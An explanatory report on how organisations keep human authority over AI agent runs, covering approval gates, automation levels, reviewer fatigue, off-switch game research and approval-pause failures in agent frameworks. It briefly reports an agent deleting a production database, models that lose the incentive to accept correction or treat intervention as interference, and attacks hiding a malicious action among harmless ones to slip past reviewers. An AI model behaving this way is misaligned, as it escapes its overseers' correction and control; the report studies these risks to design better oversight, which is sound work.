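# Human authority over AI-driven work: who decides when it advances, stops or ends

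## Phases, transitions and endings in AI-assisted work

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by repeatedly calling tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or send a payment, and using each result to choose its next step. Engineers call the ordinary software that runs this cycle the harness. A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from start to end. Some runs take seconds, while longer ones are divided into phases, such as planning, a small trial and full execution, each with its own purpose and permissions. A transition is the move from one phase to the next, and termination is the end of the run for any reason.

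Someone or something has to decide when work moves to the next phase and when it ends. When people do the work themselves, they mostly make these decisions as part of the job. A clerk who issues refunds, for example, also notices when an order looks odd and goes to ask. With an AI agent, these decisions become separate from the work itself. The organisation that deploys the agent has to settle who makes each decision and ensure that the software follows it.

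### A refund agent and four decisions

Suppose a retailer's checkout may have charged some customers twice, and the retailer has an agent search the order database for duplicate orders. The agent proposes 400 refunds, issues 20 as a trial, then issues the other 380, emails the customers and writes a report. The search changes nothing outside the run, but the refunds and emails do, and the emails can't be unsent. Engineers call such outside changes side effects.

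After the 20 trial refunds, somebody has to decide whether the run may *advance* to the remaining 380. That person will want to know whether the 20 orders really were duplicates and whether the right amounts arrived. The same kind of decision comes up between the list and the trial, and again before the emails.

A decision to *halt* can come at any moment. Suppose 150 refunds have gone out when a customer-service worker notices that the agent is counting split shipments (single orders sent in two parcels) as duplicates. The worker has partial evidence and little time, and halting will not recover the money already paid.

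Then the report arrives and states that all 400 refunds went out. This is a completion claim. The retailer still has to *accept* the work as complete, either by checking the report against the payment provider's records or by taking it on trust.

Finally, a run may stop early because someone halted it or its budget ran out at refund 250. The retailer must then decide whether to *abandon or resume* it while 150 customers wait.

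These four decisions are separate, though easily confused. A manager who approves the 380 payments has not accepted their outcome, and a worker who halts the run has not decided whether it will start again. Different people can also make these decisions. A retailer might sensibly let anyone in customer service halt the run but allow only the finance manager to advance it.

### How the loop runs and what ends it

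All this rests on a simple cycle. The harness sends the model the task, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, a tool call or both. A tool call is a structured request, for instance to refund a given amount on a given order. The harness carries out the request, since the model cannot, then adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for the next step.

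Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation of an agent fixing failing tests. On the first pass, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth, the model reports the fix in a sentence, and the loop ends because the model has not requested a tool. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes the same rule for its own command-line agent.

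An agent's final message is weak evidence that the work is finished. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, explains that this message returns control to the user and often answers the request, but may also be a follow-up question. So the refund agent can end its loop with "All 400 refunds are out" or with "Do two orders a minute apart count as duplicates?", and the harness handles both as the same event.

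Limits can also end the loop. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of passes and the money spent. A cap of two passes in the test-fixing case would have ended the run before the edit. The money cap is approximate because the software checks spending only after each model response, so the last response can push the total over the cap. A run that hits a limit returns an error label, and a separate field records whether the model finished normally, reached its maximum output length or declined the request. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software built around models, lists step counts, cost ceilings, timeouts and limits on agents starting further agents as standard controls in production harnesses. Without them, a loop can run indefinitely. A limit tracks only how much a run has used, though, so the run can hit it with one refund left to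 process or long after the useful work is done.

The bare loop has no phases, and refund 21 is simply the next pass after refund 20. Builders have to add the boundary, and Zhou and colleagues report that most long-running systems do so by giving a run named states and rules for moving between them. The harness can then wait at the boundary. Writing "stop after 20 and wait" into the prompt is much weaker, because the model may not follow the instruction and the instruction may be lost. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may disappear. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software sends again with every request. The model then receives the rule every time, but can still fail to follow it.

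Termination is not always final, either. Anthropic's software lets a developer save a session's identifier and later resume the session with the full record of what the agent read and did. Someone could therefore restart the refund run in a moment, but being able to restart it does not mean they have the authority to do so.

### Authority, ability and initiative

Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that the system and other people must then follow, which is different from the technical ability to act. An engineer with server access can stop the refund run without having the right to decide about refunds, while the finance manager who has that right may have no technical means of carrying out the decision. The agent can issue all 400 refunds in one go once it has the payment credentials.

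Agent software can narrow the gap between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do. According to Anthropic, the model chooses which tools to call, and the developer controls "whether those calls are allowed to execute". Zhou and colleagues likewise want a harness to encode what an agent may do, and under which conditions, separately from what it can do. In the refund case, the payment tool could stay locked until the finance manager unlocks it.

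A third consideration is initiative, meaning who raises the question. Zhou and colleagues describe three common arrangements. The software can pause and ask a person before each consequential action, let the agent act and show a person the results afterwards, or let the agent run until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, brings a person in. Under the last arrangement, a person may have full authority over a question but never be asked it. If split shipments don't trigger the retailer's risk signal, for example, the finance manager never gets to rule on them.

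Older research on automation made the same distinctions. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis about systems that shift tasks between person and machine as conditions change, uses "invocation authority" to mean the right to decide when the automation turns on. With agents, the right to decide when it turns off matters at least as much. In their textbook chapter *Automation*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) describe three ways to allocate tasks: automate everything possible, give each task to whichever party does it better, or minimise cost. They point out that all three can fail to leave a human with final control, and call this the authority problem. A retailer could divide the refund work efficiently and still not know who makes the final decision.

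### Schemes for dividing the decisions

The best-known scheme comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. It proposes ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. The table below uses Hornbæk and colleagues' version of the scale and applies each level to the refund payments.

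| Level | Who decides | The refund payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | A clerk finds and pays every refund |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | The agent lists every possible remedy for each order |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options | The agent shortlists a refund and a store credit |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The agent recommends a refund, and the clerk pays it |
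| 5 | The computer acts if the human approves | The agent pays once the finance manager agrees |
| 6 | The computer gives the human a set time to veto, then acts | The agent pays at five o'clock unless the manager objects |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human | The agent pays and sends the manager a list |
| 8 | The computer informs the human only if asked | The agent pays, and the manager can request the list |
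| 9 | The computer informs the human only if it decides to | The agent pays and selects what to report |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the human | The agent pays, and no objection has any effect |

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent, but they have opposite outcomes when no one responds. If the finance manager is on holiday and doesn't reply, the system makes the payment at level 6 but not at level 5.

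The refund agent might operate at different levels of this scale for different actions, such as level 5 for payments and level 7 for emails. In the bare loop, the run ends when the model stops requesting tools, and the harness then delivers the final message. Because the software ends the run and then informs the human, the ending is at level 7, even in a system where every payment requires approval at level 5.

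Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this unevenness by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function can have its own level of automation. The refund agent reads the order database (acquisition) and matches the duplicates (analysis) with almost no human help. It only proposes which customers to repay (selection), but after approval it makes the payments by itself (implementation).

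Hornbæk and colleagues explain that selecting an action, unlike drawing an inference, involves assumptions about costs and values. Inferring that two orders resemble each other is analysis. Deciding whether to refund a doubtful pair or write to the customer first is selection, because it means weighing a lost £40 against an annoyed shopper. The retailer may not want a model to make that trade-off.

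Parasuraman and colleagues choose levels of automation by considering first the effects on human performance, then the automation's reliability and the severity of its consequences. They stress that automation changes what people do and can create new coordination work for them. A designer can treat termination as another decision to select and implement, but could overlook it because it is not one of their four functions.

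In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out five levels of autonomy for present-day agents, based on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and from what its tools let it do. For example, a developer can design a very capable agent to ask the user before every step, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised all day.

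As an *operator*, a clerk at the retailer would run the duplicate search personally and ask the agent for a query or a summary. As a *collaborator*, the clerk would split the list with the agent, keep the doubtful orders and take over the agent's share whenever necessary. With the clerk as a *consultant*, the agent would plan and lead the work and ask the clerk whether gift orders count. The clerk could pause the agent or request changes, but could no longer take over. An *approver* would hear from the agent only when it got stuck or needed approval for something consequential. An *observer* could read the activity log and would have one control, an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

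Requiring the finance manager's sign-off before the trial and again before the remaining 380 payments makes the manager an approver. Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so an approver in their sense need not be a person. An observer cannot redirect a single refund but can end the whole run, so power over the ending does not shrink steadily from operator to observer. The switch can only stop the run, though, so the observer cannot use it to tell the agent to email the customers it has already repaid before stopping.

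The later *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five roles and sets stricter controls for agents with more autonomy. However, the role names are not used consistently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses "consultant" for the user, while another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers, uses it for the AI. In the first usage the agent leads the work, but in the second it contributes only when a human calls on it, so a policy that permits "consultant-level" agents could mean either.

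Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single scale from human control to computer autonomy, on which every gain for one is a loss for the other. He separates the two and argues that designers should seek both high automation and high human control. The refund agent could have both, since it may issue 380 payments in a minute without a person handling any of them, while the finance manager sets the ceiling, gives the go-ahead and can stop the batch. Separating automation from control fits the four decisions better than a single scale does, because a person can control a transition while being very little involved in the work before or after it.

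### In the loop and on the loop

Much public discussion of AI oversight uses two shorter phrases, "in the loop" and "on the loop." Barshi (2024) explains in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, an article in an aviation safety magazine, that people are in the loop when they directly control the machine, like someone driving a manual car through rush-hour traffic. "On the loop" is newer and usually means that a person supervises a process that continues unless they intervene. For agents, "in the loop" now mostly means that a person approves actions before the harness executes them.

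"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person stands relative to the work, but don't establish who may end it. A clerk who approves refunds one at a time is in the loop, but may have no right to close the job or call it complete. Even the clerk's refusal may not necessarily stop the run. When a person or a developer's rules deny a tool call in Anthropic's software, the run continues, and the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A supervisor watching a dashboard is on the loop, and may have a stop button, the right to use it, both or neither. Being on the loop also doesn't determine whether the supervisor may restart a stopped run.

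They also don't specify how carefully the person checks. Feng and colleagues observe that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs none. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount contrary evidence. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with many approval requests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts during the run in 15 of 21 production agent systems, and note that a single coding task can trigger dozens.

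## Where to require a human decision

An approval gate is a point where a run waits until someone approves or rejects what comes next. Every gate slows the run, and a refund agent that waits before each step saves the retailer very little. Designers therefore have to pick a few places for gates. They decide what triggers a review, what the reviewer judges (one payment, say, or the whole plan) and whether the review is likely to prevent enough harm to justify the time it takes.

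### What triggers a review

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as "no refund over $200 without the finance manager's approval." The rule applies however confident the agent is, and the retailer can test it before the run begins. In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that organisations define checkpoints that require human approval, for instance before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the oversight still works. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the framework to 22 January 2026 and calls it the world's first for such agents. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, so a $200 limit would not stop a hundred mistaken refunds of $50 each.

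The agent can also ask a person for a decision. This helps with questions that no rule-writer anticipated, such as whether gift orders count as duplicates, but only if the agent notices the question. An agent that confidently treats split shipments as duplicates will not ask about them. Even a good question may not reach a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design for software built around agents in which requests go first to an orchestrator, a coordinating component that decides whether to pass them on to a person.

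The orchestrator in that design can also start a review on its own when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. This can catch cases that a trigger based only on the agent's doubt would miss. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare system in which layers of AI agents check one another's work and can call in a clinician. When agents were more than 90% confident and the case still went to a clinician, the system had mostly rated the risk as high or critical.

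Finally, a person can step in unprompted, like the customer-service worker who noticed the split shipments. This can catch problems nobody predicted, but only if someone is looking, and 150 refunds had already gone out by the time the worker noticed. Since each trigger misses different problems, the retailer has good reason to combine them.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and impact

A fixed rule needs some way of telling which actions deserve a person's time. Designers commonly consider whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it does if it is wrong. The harness then allows the action, carries it out and notifies someone, or blocks it until a person decides. For the retailer, the sorting might look like this:

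| | Little damage if wrong | Serious damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Allow: add a note to an order | Notify: take a product off sale |
| Hard to undo | Notify: email one customer | Block until approved: pay 380 refunds |

A notification is useful only while someone can still act on it. The manager who learns that a product is off sale can put it back on sale within minutes. Nobody can recall the email, though a notification might lead someone to stop the next one.

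*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a version without the "notify" category. The harness checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of permitted ones, and sends whatever remains to a person, including actions that nobody anticipated. Because the harness checks the forbidden list first, a forbidden action stays forbidden even if a permission also covers it.

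The type of tool is a poor guide to which actions need a human decision. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single mouse click, which may seem minor beside a system command, can confirm a destructive operation. For the refund agent, the click on "Confirm payment" matters more than hundreds of database searches. Small actions also add up, since 380 refunds of $50 come to $19,000. Huang and Zhou therefore recommend hard limits alongside the gates, including caps on spending and on how fast the agent can act.

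People will disagree about which actions need a human decision. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three AI-simulated reviewers labeled 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe.

The limits on what an AI system may do without asking also change over time. Wang and colleagues found limits on scope, such as a list of permitted folders, in 16 of the 21 production systems they studied, and written policies in 14. Scope limits tend to loosen because every click on "always allow" widens them and nothing narrows them again. They can also be too wide from the start. Wang and colleagues attribute the July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database to a configuration that gave it write access to live data during a development task.

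### When a gate pays

Sorting identifies candidates for a gate. Whether a gate is worth having also depends on the reviewer.

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Without a gate, the average loss per action is *p* × *L*. If the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability *d*, the gate saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. Against that, every review costs *c*. The reviewer also wrongly blocks a sound action with probability *f*, at a cost of *B*, and a share (1 − *p*) of the actions are sound. The gate pays when

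*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose the retailer's agent also updates suppliers' bank details, and one update in 500 would send $5,000 to the wrong account (*p* = 0.002, *L* = $5,000). Each review takes $2 of staff time. The reviewer also wrongly blocks one sound update in 100, and each such delay costs $30, which brings the average cost of review to about $2.30 per update. Review saves an average of $10 × *d* per update, where *d* is the share of bad updates the reviewer catches, so it breaks even when *d* is about 0.23. If the reviewer catches 15% of the bad updates, review saves $1.50 per update, which is less than it costs, and the retailer would be better off without it. If the reviewer catches 90%, review saves $9 per update for the same $2.30.

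Turan complains that the field treats the human reviewer as perfect, which amounts to setting *d* at 1. With the other numbers unchanged, even a perfect reviewer is a waste of money if fewer than about one update in 2,200 is harmful. Good sorting helps because it keeps routine actions away from the reviewer, which raises *p* among those that remain.

The formula uses averages, so it works best for large numbers of moderate losses. A retailer that could not survive a particular loss might require a human decision before any action that risks it, even if requiring one has a negative expected return, much as people buy insurance.

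### Gating an action, a plan or a phase

The same arithmetic can compare gates of different sizes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the refund agent's matching rule has a fault, such as counting split shipments, and that the fault would make 100 of the remaining 380 refunds wrong, at $50 each. The expected loss is 10% of $5,000, or $500. Checking each of the 380 refunds at $2 apiece costs $760, so a gate on every refund loses money even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

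With one gate at the end of the trial phase, the finance manager spends $60 worth of time checking the 20 trial refunds. Ignoring the cost of wrongly delaying a good batch, the gate saves more than it costs on average if the manager has more than a 12% chance of catching the fault.

The phase gate does so well because the errors share a cause that the trial can expose. If the fault affects about a quarter of refunds, a random trial of 20 will almost certainly include at least one bad refund. If it affects 1% of them, the chance is only 18%. Because the trial is likely to miss a fault that rare, the retailer might still want an individual gate on unusually large refunds.

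A plan gate comes earlier, before any money moves. The manager might read that the agent will match orders by customer, amount and date, and realise that split shipments would also match. That takes foresight, whereas after the trial the manager can look at actual refunds. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that people judge long, branching plans less reliably than single actions. It also notes that when people review single actions, the burden of feedback grows with every step.

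Plans can also change after the manager approves them. Huang and Zhou recommend separating planning from execution when the order of steps depends on intermediate results, and those tasks are the most likely to depart from the approved plan. A plan gate therefore needs a rule about which changes require new approval.

### When reviews compete for attention

So far *d* has been a fixed number, but adding gates can lower it. Suppose the retailer's reviewer checks 50 bank-detail updates a day and catches 90% of the bad ones. On the earlier figures, these reviews prevent $450 of expected loss and cost $115. The retailer then adds 200 routine actions a day, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of the same $5,000 loss. The reviewer tires and now catches only 30% of bad actions of either kind, so the reviews prevent $180 of expected loss and cost $575. A new gate is worth adding only if the loss it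 prevents exceeds the cost of its reviews plus any extra loss from making the other reviews less accurate.

Turan simulated this effect using the 125 coding actions. The simulated reviewer was perfect up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. The safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer when fatigue began after 10 or 25 reviews, and 72% when it began after 50. When fatigue began after 25 reviews, 42% of dangerous actions got through under the safest policy, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation shows that full review can be less safe than partial review, but a real company can't use the 64% figure to set its own threshold.

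An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review. Against a policy that sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with 50 harmless actions, but it began to work once the attacker added enough of them.

Some experimental evidence supports requiring human decisions selectively. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more than blanket oversight did, with false alarms held at 1%. It warns that the gain may not hold at other false-alarm rates.

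*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk tier and time period. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. At the retailer, refunds might wait until morning because the finance manager has reached the day's limit.

### When software should ask

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when a question to the user is worth the interruption. The example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing.

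The method gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and picks the option with the highest expected value. Here it is with invented values for a doubtful refund:

| | Customer is owed the refund | Customer is not owed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask the manager | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Asking is slightly worse than doing the right thing immediately and much better than a wrong payment. If *q* is the probability that the customer is owed the money, paying is worth *q*, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*q*, and asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1*q*. Asking is therefore best when *q* is between about 0.29 and 0.89. The agent should do nothing below that range and pay above it.

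The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the manager is busy and an interruption lowers the value of asking by another 0.1, the range for asking narrows to between 0.43 and 0.78. Horvitz particularly emphasized the user's attention. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email than with a short one, and if the user ignored its question, it withdrew without acting. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves, without putting a value on every outcome.

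A recent test suggests that language models need similar help. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler model in which the person is always right and correct actions cost nothing. An agent should act without asking only if its chance of being correct exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. With a $2 review and a $5,000 error, it should act alone only when it is more than 99.96% sure. The gate formula gives the same answer with *d* set to 1 and *f* to 0.

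DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model received a case and a statement of how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases like it. The model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or escalate. The researchers used these choices to estimate the rule accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. The estimate for Llama 3.3 70B was over 100%, meaning it tended to escalate even when the rule was almost always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Without an accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

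Instructions helped, though not always by themselves. When an error costs four times as much as an escalation, an agent should escalate if its chance of being right is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without the costs in its prompt and 64% with them. When it also reasoned at length before answering, it reached 79%. Training it to write out the cost calculation raised its score to 100%, including on film choices, which the training had left out. But without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the trained model produced a made-up one, and its score fell to about 84%. Deployed agents seldom receive such a figure, so a retailer should measure how often its own agent escalates before relying on it to decide when a human is needed. Newer models may have quite different thresholds.

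### The off-switch game

Horvitz's calculation shows when asking is useful. Researchers concerned with more capable systems have examined the related question of whether an agent that could avoid human control would have any reason to accept it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

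Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, it yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and if it switches itself off, it yields 0. If it waits for someone who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which yields 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by waiting, even though the action is probably good.

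If the person wrongly blocks good actions and wrongly approves bad ones at the same rate *e*, waiting yields 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Waiting beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would yield 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10*e*, so waiting would be better only if the person erred less than 5% of the time. In this symmetrical case, whenever the robot favours acting, it has reason to wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

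Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limit with a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. They also show that a robot has no reason to wait for a person whose answers are unrelated to the action's value. In the example above, having a manager who approves everything yields the same value of 2 as having no gate, minus the cost of the review.

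Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait but, past a certain point, makes it less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making it doubt everything. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an agent at the other extreme, which treats its goal as settled, can regard human intervention as interference from which it has nothing to learn.

### Objections to the game

The basic result assumes a single decision, no penalty for asking the person, a person who knows the action's value, and no other way for the robot to learn that value. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (CIRL is the family of models that includes this game) relaxes some of these assumptions. In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds, action A is worth −1 and action B is worth +1. The robot proposes A, and the person tells it to shut down. A robot that maximises value stays on, because it can still propose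 B. The post's remedy is a third reply, "wait," which rejects the proposal without ending the game. The refund agent needs the same distinction between "don't pay this one" and "end the run."

Other objections concern errors in the robot's model of the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that even a reversed sign in the robot's representation of human preferences can remove its incentive to accept correction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a wrong model of preferences can make a robot overconfident and less obedient than it should be. The calculation therefore protects people only if the robot is uncertain about the preferences it has wrong.

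Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent may place no value on learning. For example, one that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid information in case it misleads. The agent may also misread the person's answer. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant is 90% sure that its user will like an expensive hotel. Booking it outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The margin is so small that misreading little more than 1% of answers would make asking the worse choice.

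The person may also lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The code suits only one version of an operating system, old or new. Only the assistant knows which, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. Code for the new version crashes a computer running the old one, while code for the old version merely fails on the new one. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code, and 1.75 if it asks only about code for the new version and runs code for the old version without asking. Even a perfectly rational user is sometimes a poor judge, because the user can't see the code.

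Always asking the user becomes optimal again if the user sees everything relevant that the assistant sees. This is a reason to show the finance manager the matched orders along with the proposed payment. Partial disclosure is less dependable, because Garber and colleagues prove that a limited exchange of messages can make the assistant defer less often.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the model to repeated decisions with burdensome oversight. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the person either trusts it or oversees it. They prove that if the two sides' rewards are related in a particular way and asking is a burden, the agent can't gain from acting more independently at the person's expense. They also trained two language models to play the two roles on tasks with vague instructions, where an agent might give the wrong guests access to a smart lock.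 Safety violations fell, although a model stood in for the human.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game in which the agent and the person each have private information, and a request for oversight can be evidence. If the agent asks only when something looks wrong, a request gives the person reason to look harder, but that signal is lost if the agent asks about everything.

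In both games, the person cannot override an agent that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to study the agent's incentives in isolation. The retailer does not have to accept this restriction, because its harness can keep the payment tool locked whether or not the agent asks.

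## How an approval pause works and how it fails

To lock the payment tool until a manager agrees, the harness has to suspend a running program, save its place, wait for hours or days, and then do exactly what the manager decided. Tests published in 2026 found faults at each of these stages in popular agent frameworks, the ready-made harnesses that companies build their agents on.

### From request to resumption

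Suppose the refund agent proposes a $240 refund. *Human in the loop*, a developer guide from LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, describes what happens next. The harness compares the tool call with a list of tools that need approval. If the payment tool is on the list, the harness saves the run's state and pauses the run. The manager then sees the tool's name and arguments, which here are the order number and the amount.

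An approval can stay open for months or years without keeping an agent running, according to *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. In the guide's sample code for expense claims, the software sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a more senior manager after 24, and stops waiting after seven days. The developer decides whether silence then counts as a rejection. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, stores the complete call, including its parameters and risk assessment, so that the call sent to the approver is the one that runs after approval. It also lets the agent work on other tasks while it waits.

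The manager can approve the refund, edit it (to $200, say) or reject it with a comment, which the model receives in place of a result. LangChain offers a fourth reply, "respond," for tools meant only to ask a person something. If a manager uses it to refuse a payment, the model treats the reply as a successful result and may carry on as though the money had gone out. LangChain warns that large edits can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once.

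Then the run resumes, though not necessarily from where it stopped. LangChain explains that LangGraph reruns the block of code containing the pause from the beginning. If that block emails the customer "we are reviewing your refund" before it pauses, the customer gets the email twice. Developers can avoid this by placing side effects after the pause or by making them idempotent, which means that repeating them changes nothing. For example, setting an order's status to "under review" twice has the same result as setting it once. Cloudflare's system for agents that write code also restarts the program, but it replays the results of completed calls from a log instead of making the calls again.

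Some documented failures are worse, because an action can run after a manager rejects it, or run twice. LangChain lets developers pause only certain calls, and the harness applies the developer's rule again when the run resumes. For example, the retailer's rule might pause any refund that takes the day's total above $5,000. If the manager rejects one the next morning, after the total has reset to zero, the rule no longer requires a review, so the harness ignores the rejection and pays the refund. LangChain tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call. Tools can run twice when a manager answers several requests together and one answer is invalid. The tools for the other requests can run while those requests still appear as pending, and answering them again runs the tools a second time.

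### What people expect a pause to do

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, wrote down what an operator would reasonably expect of these controls, as a "barrier contract" with four clauses:

- **Approval:** no gated action takes effect between the pause and the decision.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** each action takes effect at most once.
- **Cancellation or timeout:** once the caller (the person or program that started the run) sees that it has stopped, nothing more from that run takes effect.

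An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for instance when it hands over an email for delivery. No vendor formally promises this contract. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and from vendors' wording, such as LangGraph's phrase "pause graph execution." Khan therefore reports mismatches with expectations without saying which of them are bugs.

To test the contract, Khan wrote small programs that use each framework's controls without any AI model, so the outcome depends only on the framework. One places an approval pause next to an action that adds a line to a log, then checks whether the line appears before anyone has decided. Khan ran the programs on six frameworks and got the same verdicts in at least three separate computing environments.

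| Framework | Parallel action takes effect during the pause | Earlier action repeats on resumption | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
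| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before the action | Not tested | Yes, on a separate thread | The timeout error arrives only after the action |

All five frameworks with an approval gate before the action let the parallel action through. CrewAI is the exception in the first column only because the control Khan examined asks for human feedback after the tool has run.

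### The email that leaves during the pause

This leak happens when an agent requests two actions in the same turn and only one needs approval. Suppose the refund agent requests the $240 refund, which needs approval, and an email telling the customer the money is on its way, which doesn't. The framework suspends the refund, but the email goes out while the manager is still reading. If the manager then rejects the refund, the retailer has already promised it to the customer.

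A faster decision by the manager would not stop the parallel action, because in Khan's traces it finishes before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver the decision. Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause took effect during it, but none of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended on the approval did. The problem is therefore confined to the step in which the pause occurs.

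One could argue that this isn't a fault, because the retailer never put a gate on the email and the software followed its instructions. Khan replies that someone who requires approval for a refund isn't thinking about how the software schedules parallel work. That is a fair point about the refund, but a gate on the refund doesn't definitely show that the retailer wanted the email to wait too.

LangChain's settings allow either behaviour. In the current default mode, the harness pauses after the model's reply and before any tool call from that turn runs, so the email waits as well. In the newer "per-call" mode, only the gated calls wait and the others run right away. LangChain recommends the newer mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. If a retailer switches without reviewing its list of gated tools, emails that used to wait during a pause could be sent right away.

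### Actions that repeat or arrive late

The repeats happen because LangGraph reruns a block from its start. In Khan's test, an action placed before the approval request took effect once before the pause and again after the approval. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK record completed work and don't repeat it.

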